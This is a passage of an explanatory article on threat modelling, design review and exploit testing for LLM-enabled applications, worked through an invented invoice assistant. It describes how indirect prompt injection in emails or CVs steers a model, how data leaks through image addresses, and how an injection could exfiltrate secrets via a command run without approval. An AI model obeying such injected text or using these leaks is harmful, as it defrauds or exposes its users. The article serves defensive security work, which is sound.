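# Design Review and Exploit Testing of Safeguards in AI-Enabled Applications

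## AI-enabled applications, their threats and their safeguards

An AI-enabled application is software in which an AI model's output affects what users see or what the system does. The model is usually a large language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). On its own, the model produces only text. The application gives it written instructions, documents to draw on, tools such as a search function or an email account, and permissions that determine what each tool is allowed to access. Developers add safeguards around these parts, which are measures meant to prevent, limit or detect threats.

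Design review and exploit testing are two ways to find out whether the safeguards work. In a design review, engineers reason about the architecture and its safeguards without attacking the running system. In an exploit test, authorised testers try to make a threat happen in a running system. Security engineers did both long before language models existed, and much of what they learned still applies. The changes needed are mostly due to how a model handles text.

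In an invented example, a company's employees use its invoice assistant to deal with suppliers. The assistant reads suppliers' emails, searches past invoices, edits the supplier register (the company's list of suppliers and their bank accounts), sends replies and prepares payments.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to prepare payment for an invoice that came by email. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of such a request into eight stages, and the path through the assistant is much the same.

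The employee's message goes first to the client, an ordinary program that runs the exchange. The client looks up which tools are available. Many applications do this through the Model Context Protocol, which Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes as a standard interface between language models and outside tools and data. The client then assembles the prompt, the text that the model will continue, from the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the employee's request and the supplier's email. It may also add documents found by searching the company's files, or notes from earlier conversations. The model receives all of this as one long text.

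The model now writes either an answer or a request for a tool call. The request is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to give it, such as the invoice search and the supplier's name. It has no effect until the client reads it and ordinary code carries out the search. The client then adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again, and the model may request a second tool, such as the one that prepares payments. This loop can repeat many times before the model writes a final answer and the client shows it to the employee.

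Text on this path crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The supplier's email comes from outside the company, and anyone could have written it, yet it ends up in the same prompt as the developer's instructions. The model's request for a tool call crosses another boundary when it reaches code that handles money. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as its own security boundary. According to the same guidance, many teams see more failures in the gaps between components, where nobody has made the controls explicit, than at the obvious boundaries. It offers no figures, but the claim is plausible for this path because no single component is responsible for detecting that a sentence in an email has started to act as an instruction.

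### Threat, weakness, exploit

A threat is a specific way in which someone or something could harm an asset of the application. An asset is anything worth protecting, such as money, confidential data or the accuracy of a record. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction to approve him in his CV. The threat is that a candidate gets an interview by manipulating the score. The weakness is the property of the system that lets this happen, namely that text inside a CV can steer the model. The exploit is the concrete input that uses the weakness, in this case the doctored CV. A recruiter reading each CV before sending an invitation would be a safeguard.

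The Microsoft guidance on risk also counts accidents that involve no attacker, such as users accepting a wrong answer because the design makes the error hard to spot. Not all attacks resemble the CV example either. Zhang and colleagues list fourteen categories of threat, including requests that send the application into endless, expensive loops and shared memory that shows one user's data to another.

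A model can follow instructions in a stranger's text without causing harm. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, points out that developers put text into a prompt so that it will influence the output. The company counts this influence as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. Testers therefore have to specify which harmful effect they are looking for.

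### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, and the person using the application is the victim. The CV is an indirect injection because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that the system will later read. An attacker can hide the text from human readers, for instance by using white letters on a white background. According to Microsoft, a plain text file can carry an injection, as can images, audio and video if the model accepts them.

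In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break rules that its maker built into it, such as a refusal to produce offensive material. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has complained that people use it when they mean jailbreaking, and he titled a post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024). Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. Blue41, a site at the Belgian university KU Leuven, instead defines jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as phishing.

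Sources use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes widely read lists of software risks, equated direct injection with jailbreaking in an older entry, *LLM01*, but its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, written for Microsoft, calls a jailbreak a "direct prompt attack". According to the OECD, the US standards institute's taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), covers direct injection, indirect injection and "misuse violations".

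Whatever an attack is called, an application tester needs to know whose rules it breaks. The model's maker is in the best position to deal with jailbreaks. Much of the work of defending against prompt injection falls to the application's developer, who decides whether the same model can read a stranger's email and use a payment tool.

### Three properties that complicate testing

The same input can give different outputs because models commonly choose each token partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next identical attempt. If an attack works in one attempt out of twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, and a tester who makes ten independent attempts still has about a 60 per cent chance of missing it (0.95 to the tenth power). Testers therefore repeat attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a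 stated harmful effect. Rare failures also matter because, as Microsoft observes, a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a service with users worldwide.

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged component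 that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

He bases this argument on how present models work and presents it only as likely. Researchers train models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, which lowers the risk. But an attacker can rephrase an injection in endless ways, so a filter that stops every attack on a tester's list may still miss a new wording.

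Without tools, a manipulated model produces bad text, which can be harmful if somebody believes it. When the application acts on the model's output, David C estimates that the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the tools. Even a tool that looks harmless can leak data. Microsoft describes leaks in which the model's answer contains the address of an image on the attacker's server, with confidential data inside the address. When the user's browser fetches the image, it sends the data to the attacker. Willison, in his series of posts *Prompt injection*, warns above all against combining private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Testers can miss these attacks if they only read the model's answers, so they also have to check which emails the application sent, which records it changed and which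 addresses the browser contacted.

### Deterministic and probabilistic safeguards

A deterministic safeguard is a rule that ordinary code outside the model enforces, such as a permission check. A probabilistic safeguard depends on a model's judgement. Microsoft uses both, and defines a probabilistic safeguard as one that makes an attack less likely to succeed and a deterministic safeguard as one that can guarantee that a particular attack fails, even in a system that contains a language model.

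Microsoft uses both kinds of defence in its own products. One of its probabilistic defences, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The application puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes all of it, and the prompt instructs the model not to follow any instructions inside. This makes a successful injection less likely but doesn't rule it out. Another probabilistic defence is a classifier, a model that labels incoming text as harmless or suspicious and can err in either direction. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a data leak through image addresses of the kind described above, Microsoft blocked that route, so data can't leave that way even if an injection succeeds.

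Microsoft prefers deterministic safeguards where they are possible, but nobody yet knows how to detect indirect injection deterministically. Deterministic safeguards also guarantee only what their code specifies. If an administrator has given an employee the wrong permissions, the permission check will enforce them every time.

Other practitioners hold a similar view. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the attack would not make the top ten if the ranking were based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.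 OWASP advises teams to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do. This advice depends little on which explanation is correct. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, asks for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

The invoice assistant starts with five safeguards of mixed kinds.

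| Label | Safeguard | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | A classifier looks for prompt injection in incoming text | Probabilistic |
| S2 | A rule in the prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in emails | Probabilistic |
| S3 | The payment service checks the receiving account against the supplier register | Deterministic |
| S4 | A person must approve any payment above 1,000 euros (an illustrative figure) | Code holds the payment; a person decides |
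| S5 | The invoice search checks the employee's permissions | Deterministic |

S4 fits neither definition neatly because code can enforce the wait for approval, but the quality of the approval depends on a human. Microsoft reserves this kind of safeguard for impacts it cannot sufficiently detect or limit by other means, and accepts the inconvenience it adds to a product.

### Five ways to examine an application

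Security teams review an application's design and test the application by attacking it. These two activities have different inputs and outputs.

| Activity | Takes in | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | A description of the system, its assets and its possible attackers | A threat model, including the threats that follow |
| Design review | The architecture, its safeguards and the threat model | Gaps and doubtful assumptions, with proposed changes |
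| Exploit testing | A running system and a threat to attempt | A result for that threat, and findings |
| Red teaming | A running application and an attacker's goal | Routes that reached the goal, and findings |
| Conventional penetration testing | Networks, servers and software within an agreed scope | Findings about flaws in code and configuration |

A finding consists of a confirmed weakness, its effect and the steps to reproduce it. Developers can turn findings into regression tests, which are repeatable tests that show whether a corrected weakness has returned. Threat modelling and design review do not produce findings in this sense, because nobody has attacked the system yet. However, they take few resources and can begin before the software exists. Threat modellers often use a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six kinds.

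Red teaming is a form of exploit testing in which testers pursue an attacker's goal by any route they choose. An ordinary exploit test might check whether a forged email gets past the classifier. A red team might instead try to obtain a confidential document, possibly without involving the classifier at all. Conventional penetration testers also break into systems with permission, but they look mainly for familiar flaws, such as a missing login check or an outdated server. AI-enabled applications can have these flaws too, so they also need penetration testing. But a penetration test limited to such flaws will miss an email that steers the model while every server works as intended.

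The term "red team" dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the American military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation at its request, often without warning the blue team that defends it, and may also break into the building and deceive employees. Developers of language models later borrowed the term for attempts to draw harmful output from a model, even one with no tools or company data attached. The term now covers both this work and attacks on whole applications, so a developer may have red-teamed a model thoroughly before anyone has tried to exploit the application built on it.

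## Threat modelling: from a system diagram to a list of threats

Reviewers and testers work from the threat model's list of threats, so they may never examine a threat that the list leaves out. Many teams build the list by answering four questions that Adam Shostack, a security engineer formerly at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014.

### Shostack's four questions

A team can answer the question *What are we working on?* from whatever it has, such as design documents, a whiteboard sketch and the developers' knowledge. The result should be a picture of the system that everyone agrees on. According to an introductory text from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, it should include the system's users, components, data and trust boundaries. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, warns against changing the question to "What are we building?",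 because the team may then feel obliged to analyse everything, including finished parts that would be expensive to change.

*What can go wrong?* The team answers this question by working from the system diagram, often with a list of reminders such as STRIDE, to produce the list of threats. Shostack kept the word "threat" out of the question so that people without security training could answer it. For example, an accounts clerk at the company that uses the invoice assistant may know that fraudsters like to announce a supplier's "new bank account", a trick that a developer may never have heard of.

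*What are we going to do about it?* The team decides whether to mitigate each threat, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. These decisions become tasks for the developers. Shostack doesn't count the time spent on those tasks as part of threat modelling, since that would make the practice look slower than it is. The team may also drop a feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity cards, which the company must then protect even though it never uses them again.

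The team answers *Did we do a good job?* by looking at everything it has produced so far. The simplest answer is a mechanical check that there is a diagram, that the team found threats and filed tickets for them, and that somebody fixed the problems. A team can pass this check and still have missed most of the threats. Shostack also asks participants whether they would do it again, and whether later penetration tests turn up fewer or milder problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners that includes him, calls only for a "good enough" job. He thinks this wording helps beginners but draws attention away from the long term.

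### Drawing the system

The system diagram is usually a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the application), processes that do something with data, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe how analysts first draw a context diagram of the system and the users and third parties around it, then add the processes and stores inside. The analysts also write down their security assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on a connection, because some threats exist only under certain assumptions.

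The context diagram of the invoice assistant shows a single process surrounded by an employee, an approver, and the senders and recipients of emails. The next diagram must split that process into its parts. A single box labelled "AI" would hide the fact that a stranger's email and the developer's instructions are combined inside it, so prompt assembly needs its own box, separate from the model. Memory, retrieval and each tool also need their own boxes. The flows between these boxes are as follows.

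| Flow | From and to | What travels | Why trust changes here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Employee to prompt assembly | A request | Employees have different permissions |
| 2 | Email sender to prompt assembly | An email and its attachments | Anyone can write to the company |
| 3 | Memory to prompt assembly | Notes from earlier conversations | An old email may have influenced a note |
| 4 | Invoice search to prompt assembly | Past invoices | Suppliers wrote them, and departments may not share them |
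| 5 | Prompt assembly to model | The whole prompt | Instructions and data now form one text |
| 6 | Model to tool code | Requests for tool calls | Generated text is about to have effects |
| 7 | Tool code to supplier register | Changes to a supplier's record | Later payments depend on the record |
| 8 | Tool code to email recipient | Replies | Data leaves the company |
| 9 | Tool code to payment service | Payments | Money may leave the company |
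| 10 | Payment service to approver and back | Payment details, then a decision | A person's judgement replaces a rule |
| 11 | Client to employee | The final answer | The employee may act on it |

Suppliers wrote the invoices in flow 4, so an invoice could contain an injection that stays in the archive until a search retrieves it. This risk is easy to misjudge because the archive is the company's own.

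In its February 2026 guidance on risk in AI systems, Microsoft tells teams to model the system as it really operates, since design documents tend to simplify. Teams should find out how people use the application, whether it acts only on request or also by itself, and what enforces each human approval. For example, if employees routinely ask the assistant to deal with the whole inbox every morning, flow 2 carries emails that no employee has read. For flow 10, the diagram should record what the approver sees. If the approver relies on a summary the model wrote, an email that steers the model can also influence the approval.

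Shostack sees no need for new symbols to draw language models or the servers that connect them to tools, but some researchers have extended the diagrams with special elements for prompts and pre-trained models. Either kind of diagram needs to show the trust boundaries. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) recalls that shortly after a class had discussed the importance of trust boundaries, a student found a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although it had none.

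### STRIDE applied to the model

Threat modellers have used STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, for more than 25 years. Each kind of element in the system diagram is open to some or all of them. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, while data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes are open to all of these and to elevation of privilege. The AI model is a process, so an analyst considers all six threats to it.

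| Category | Meaning | At the invoice assistant's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or program | An email imitates the developer's instructions |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | An email alters the account number in a payment request |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | The logs can't show whether a payment began with the employee or with an email |
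| Information disclosure | Someone obtains data they may not see | The model copies a confidential invoice into a reply |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A huge attachment keeps the model busy |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that they should not have | An outsider edits the supplier register through the assistant |

A single malicious email could fill nearly every row of the STRIDE table, because STRIDE sorts threats mostly by their effect. No category is specific to text that steers a model, so an analyst who doesn't already know about prompt injection may well list stolen passwords under spoofing and overlook the email.

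### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a counterpart to STRIDE for language models. The name is an acronym of eight prompts, shown here with questions a team might ask about the invoice assistant.

| Prompt | A question for the invoice assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Could a supplier's email steer the model? |
| Hallucination | What happens if the model makes up an amount or an account number? |
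| Anthropomorphization | Does the design expect the model to obey a rule because a person would? |
| Non-explainability | Could the company explain to an auditor why the assistant prepared a payment? |
| Training issues | Could flawed or poisoned training data change how the model handles some invoices? |
| Over-reliance | Does the approver check the account, or trust the assistant? |
| Missing security engineering | Has anyone reviewed the login and the email server? |
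| Biases | Does the model treat suppliers differently because of their language or names? |

Several of these prompts help reveal problems that can occur without an attacker, which STRIDE would be unlikely to suggest. The one on anthropomorphization is also relevant to S2, the rule in the prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in emails. A person would understand such a rule, but Shostack asks whether telling a model not to do something might even make the model more likely to do it. He gives no evidence for this.

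PHANTOM-B covers only the parts of a system that contain or call a language model. It is meant for people who use a model, whether they run it themselves or reach it through a provider, rather than people who train one. Users can do little about poisoned training data beyond choosing their model carefully. STRIDE still applies to the whole system, including the parts PHANTOM-B leaves out. A missing permission check in the invoice archive, for example, has nothing to do with how models work, and PHANTOM-B covers it only under the catch-all "missing security engineering".

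Shostack deliberately left safeguards out of PHANTOM-B because other sources describe them and they change faster than the threats. This keeps the list short, but a team has to look elsewhere for ways to address the threats it finds, which is a matter for the design review. He intends the eight items as prompts for finding specific threats, so a team need not argue about which heading a threat belongs under. He recommends trying PHANTOM-B but reports no trial that measures whether teams find more threats with it.

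### ATLAS, the OWASP lists and MAESTRO

Other resources are more detailed but take more work to use. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and mitigations. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. Each technique is labelled according to the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for instance, means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents and language models, from a joint project with companies. It also reports a filter for the evidence labels and a move to monthly releases.

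ATLAS gives threat modellers evidence that an attack is more than hypothetical, and it shows how attackers combine steps. MITRE (2026) used it in this way for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by mapping attack patterns to techniques and then looking for the techniques attackers depend on. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks values it as a shared vocabulary, without which teams often overlook risks or merely tick boxes. However, somebody has to learn a catalogue of well over a hundred entries and keep up with it every month.

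OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models is much quicker to read. Besides prompt injection, it includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than is safe, and "improper output handling", which means passing on the model's output without checking it. As Karagjaur (2025) points out in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, the list covers only the top risks and is not a comprehensive threat model. For agents with access to tools, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* refers developers to a separate OWASP guide, *Agentic AI – Threats and mitigations*. Unlike PHANTOM-B, this guide includes safeguards. A team building an assistant with tools would therefore have to work through both OWASP documents and merge the overlapping entries itself.

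MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework for AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers, and the analyst looks for threats within and between them. This could help when many agents work together, but an application with one model and a few tools may not need so much structure.

In a table comparing these resources, Shostack rates PHANTOM-B low in effort both to learn and to use, ATLAS high in both, and OWASP's list for language models low to learn and medium to use. He also finds that the OWASP list adds few threats of its own, since two of its entries, sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, are both cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. He rates MAESTRO "very high" in effort to learn and "high" in effort to use, partly because it departs from his four questions, but he does not evaluate which threats it covers or in how much detail. Shostack has an interest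 in these ratings, since he invented PHANTOM-B, the only tool in the table rated low for both kinds of effort, and his company sells training in threat modelling. His comparison with ATLAS is still believable, because PHANTOM-B's eight prompts are quicker to learn than ATLAS's hundred techniques.

### Assets, forbidden actions and priorities

All these lists start from attacks. Microsoft's guidance starts from assets, and counts among them things that teams often protect too little, such as users' trust, the correctness of answers and the integrity of the actions that an agent takes. Thinking about assets leads to the question of which actions the system should never take, whatever the benefit. The team can answer this before it knows a single attack. For the invoice assistant, three such rules might be:

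- never pay money into an account that no person has verified;
- never send an invoice to someone outside the company who has no right to it;
- never show an employee an invoice that the employee may not open directly.

A team with a long list of threats also needs to rank them. The traditional method multiplies each threat's impact by its likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails for very large systems, because a tiny likelihood makes a severe threat look negligible. If one interaction in a million fails, a service with a billion interactions a day has 1,000 failures a day. Microsoft therefore ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure may go to human reviewers, while a frequent one needs an automatic control because people could not keep up.

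The traditional method can account for the 1,000 failures by also multiplying by the number of interactions, so the arithmetic alone doesn't refute it. At an illustrative 2,000 interactions a day, the invoice assistant would have one such failure only every 500 days. A better reason to set likelihood aside is that nobody knows it. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* lists "Estimate the likelihood that an attacker will..." among the tasks left to readers of guidance, who may know no more than its authors. Attacks also don't occur at random. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it again, so a one-in-a-million failure becomes a daily one.

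The severity of an attack depends on the system and the scenario. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scores each threat by severity. It rates an attack that wastes tokens as more severe in one scenario than in its general list, because the attacker there needs no special privileges. A team can take a threat from a catalogue, but it has to work out the severity for its own system.

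### Three threats to the invoice assistant

Using the diagram and the forbidden actions, the team can work backwards from each flow through which the assistant causes an effect (7, 8, 9 and 11). For each flow, the team identifies the worst possible effect, then traces which incoming text could cause it.

Flow 9 makes payments. The payment request depends on the model's output, which depends on the prompt, and the prompt contains an email that anyone could have written. An attacker could therefore try to redirect the money to another account (T1) in two ways. The email could make the model name the attacker's account in the payment request. It could instead make the model change the supplier's record through flow 7, and the attacker would then wait for a genuine invoice to arrive.

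Flow 8 sends emails to external recipients. Here the team finds the "lethal trifecta" that Willison warns against, because a single incoming email can make the model both search the invoices and send them out. The team lists this threat as T2.

Flow 11 returns an answer to an employee, who is a legitimate user but may still want to see what another department pays its consultants. T3 requires no injection, because a plain question is enough if the search returns more than the employee is allowed to see.

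| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | An email redirects a payment | An email makes the assistant send out confidential invoices | An employee obtains another department's invoices |
| Asset | The company's money and the accuracy of the register | Confidentiality of invoices towards outsiders | Confidentiality of invoices between departments |
| Attacker | Anyone who can email the company | Anyone who can email the company | An employee with a valid account |
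| Entry point | Flow 2 | Flow 2 | Flow 1 |
| Path | 2, 5, 6, 9; or 2, 5, 6, 7 and later 9 | 2, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 5, 6, 4, 5, 11 |
| Impact | The company loses the amount of the payment | Prices and bank details reach a stranger for good | Confidential terms spread inside the company |

T1 and T2 rank above T3 by impact because money in a stranger's account is hard to recover and a sent email can't be recalled, whereas the company has at least some authority over its own employee. The paths show what an attacker would attempt if there were no safeguards. The design review must establish whether S1 to S5 block them.

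A real list would be longer and would include the huge attachment from the STRIDE table and the invented account number from the PHANTOM-B table. The invented number would misdirect a payment as T1 does, but without an attacker. The three listed threats differ enough in attacker and path that a safeguard against one may do nothing against another.

### How complete and consistent threat models are

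To count the threats a list has missed, researchers need a better reference to compare it with, and most have used expert judgement. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. They concluded that STRIDE is not difficult to learn but takes a lot of time, and that many threats go undetected. Results from students are limited evidence about professionals, but a company without security specialists may be in a similar position to the students.

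Analysts can apply STRIDE to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between elements. In an early experiment, teams that went element by element found more correct threats per hour and made fewer errors. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the comparison with other students and found the opposite ranking on both measures. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the difference in the replication was not statistically significant. The choice of variant probably matters less than who does the analysis.

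The length of a threat list is a poor measure of its quality. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares two teams in the car industry. One used STRIDE and documented 27 threats, while the other used a variant designed to keep the list short and documented 13. The researchers found 15 of the 27 too vague to judge, which left the STRIDE team with 12 correct threats against the other team's 13.

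Methods made for AI systems also have gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's ten categories, nine of which were relevant. A method based on STRIDE covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection, although it included attacks in which someone manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour. The other two methods each covered four, including prompt injection. One of these used ordinary diagrams and the other used special symbols for AI components, so the symbols did not widen coverage on this system.

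All three methods missed excessive agency and improper output handling. These would be serious omissions for the invoice assistant, because T1 and T2 cause harm through the tools that act on the model's output. The study covers only one system. The researchers examined only the processes that involve a model and the flows around them, which may explain why the methods also missed threats from the software supply chain. The researchers also had to judge which threat matched which category.

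Language models can now draft threat models, and the evidence on their drafts is mixed. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) checked threat models against the known flaws in two deliberately vulnerable applications instead of an expert's list. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE without a language model. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable. Coverage is the share of known flaws that were covered.

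On the smaller application, ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 4. The larger one, a banking application, had 63 flaws. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of them from the diagram alone, 54 with extra documentation, and 52 with still more documentation. The merged results of the last two configurations covered 58. Microsoft's tool covered 35 and missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support.

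Longer lists have an advantage on this measure because irrelevant threats don't lower the score. The researchers were also testing their own product. Two other evaluations are less encouraging. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of human novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had found. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight models, in 52 configurations, sorted threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to rely on.

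These results may be compatible. Deliberately vulnerable applications are built for teaching and practice, so their flaws are mostly well known and appear often in a language model's training data. An expert's list also includes threats specific to one system. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so current ones might do better on both. For now, it makes sense to use a model to draft a second list, preferably from several runs, which people merge with their own.

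### Threats that nobody foresaw

Even a careful team can list only the threats that its members or tools identify. Microsoft concedes in its guidance that nobody can anticipate every misuse of an AI system. Some threats arise only from how parts of a system combine. Shostack calls these "compositional threats" and says the possibility of missing them haunts some practitioners. He is wary of searching for them because the more of the system a team examines, the smaller the share of its findings it can act on.

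A team can foresee a harm without foreseeing the attack that causes it. For example, a rule that the assistant must never pay into an unverified account applies whether an injection arrives in an email, is hidden in an image, is written in a language that the classifier handles badly, or uses a method that no one has invented yet. If ordinary code enforces the rule, the team needs to know only where payments leave the system. Shostack makes a related point about PHANTOM-B by comparison with music. New songs appear all the time, but most of them belong to a known genre, and a listener who knows the genres can make sense of them.

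This works only for harms that somebody has thought of. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier promising early payment, and the supplier holds the company to it. A team that had listed money, invoices and the register as its assets might never have asked what the assistant's emails could commit the company to. A catalogue of attacks would not have helped either, because the harm involved no attacker. Teams therefore have to return to the list when the application gets a new tool, when something goes wrong, and when a red team reaches its goal by a route nobody had written down.

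## Design review: examining the safeguards on paper

In a design review, engineers work out whether the planned safeguards would stop each threat in the threat model. They base their conclusions on documents and on what the participants know.

### Who attends and what they read

Microsoft calls threat modelling a shared responsibility of engineering, product and design, and a design review needs a similar mix of people. At the company with the invoice assistant, the developers can explain what the code does, and a product manager can agree to drop a feature that nobody knows how to defend. An administrator knows which accounts and network rules the assistant runs with. A clerk who approves payments knows how much attention an approval gets on a busy day. Someone who didn't build the assistant should lead the meeting, because the people who built it can easily assume it works as they intended.

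Besides the diagram and the threat list, the reviewers need:

- the prompt template, with the places where outside text enters it;
- the parameters of every tool, and the account under which each tool runs;
- the permissions of those accounts, and the rules for outgoing network traffic;
- the screen on which a person approves a payment;
- a sample of what the logs will contain.

Microsoft recommends logging the inputs, tools and data sources behind each action. Reviewers can check this on paper by picking a payment and asking which log entry would show that it began with an email.

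### Four questions about each threat

*Which safeguard addresses the threat?* If there is none, the team has to add one or accept the risk.

Reviewers ask where the system enforces each safeguard so they can tell whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. NCC Group, a security consultancy that tests AI-enabled applications, warns in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* against adding a separate check to each function that a model can call, because developers easily forget one and leave that function unchecked. It recommends that every call carry the user's own login session and pass the same checks as a request from the ordinary website, so that a call without valid authorisation fails by default.

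*What has to be true for the safeguard to work?* *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes a safeguard that relied on a false assumption. Claude Code, a programming assistant, asked for human approval before it ran many of the commands that could send data to unknown servers. It ran a command for testing network connections without asking, on the assumption that the command was safe. But that command looks up an address on an outside server, so an injection could leak secrets from the developer's machine by putting them in the address.

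The reviewers consider what happens if the model does exactly what the attacker asks. The position paper recommends treating the model as a component that might do anything, which is how an operating system treats any program it runs. The argument for the system's security should then hold for every model, including a manipulated one. To test it, the reviewers cross out the safeguards that depend on a model's judgement and follow each attack path again.

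For the three threats to the invoice assistant, the answers are as follows.

| | T1: an email redirects a payment | T2: an email makes the assistant send out invoices | T3: an employee obtains another department's invoices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | S1, S2, S3, S4 | S1, S2 | S5 |
| Place of enforcement | Classifier and model (S1, S2); payment service (S3, S4) | Classifier and model | Invoice search |
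| What has to be true | The register is correct; the approver checks the account | The classifier spots the email, or the model obeys its prompt | The search knows which employee is asking |
| If the model obeys the attacker | The payment service refuses an unknown account | The invoices leave the company | The search returns only what the employee may open |

S5 works if the search takes the employee's identity from the login session. If it accepted a name written by the model, the model could write somebody else's. NCC Group advises hiding such values from the model and letting ordinary code fill them in.

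After the reviewers cross out safeguards S1 and S2, only S3 and S4 still apply to T1. S4 doesn't cover a payment of 900 euros, so small payments depend on S3 alone. The reviewers note that S3 works only if the register is correct, but they don't ask who can change the register. The red team will later exploit this oversight.

Only two probabilistic safeguards remain against T2, the classifier and the model's prompt rule, and they may fail on the same emails. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the classifier misses 5 per cent of malicious emails and the model fails to follow its prompt rule for 10 per cent of them. If the failures were independent, only 0.5 per cent of the emails would get past both. But an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence may both get past the classifier and cause the model to break the rule. In the worst case, every email that the classifier misses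 also works on the model, and 5 per cent succeed.

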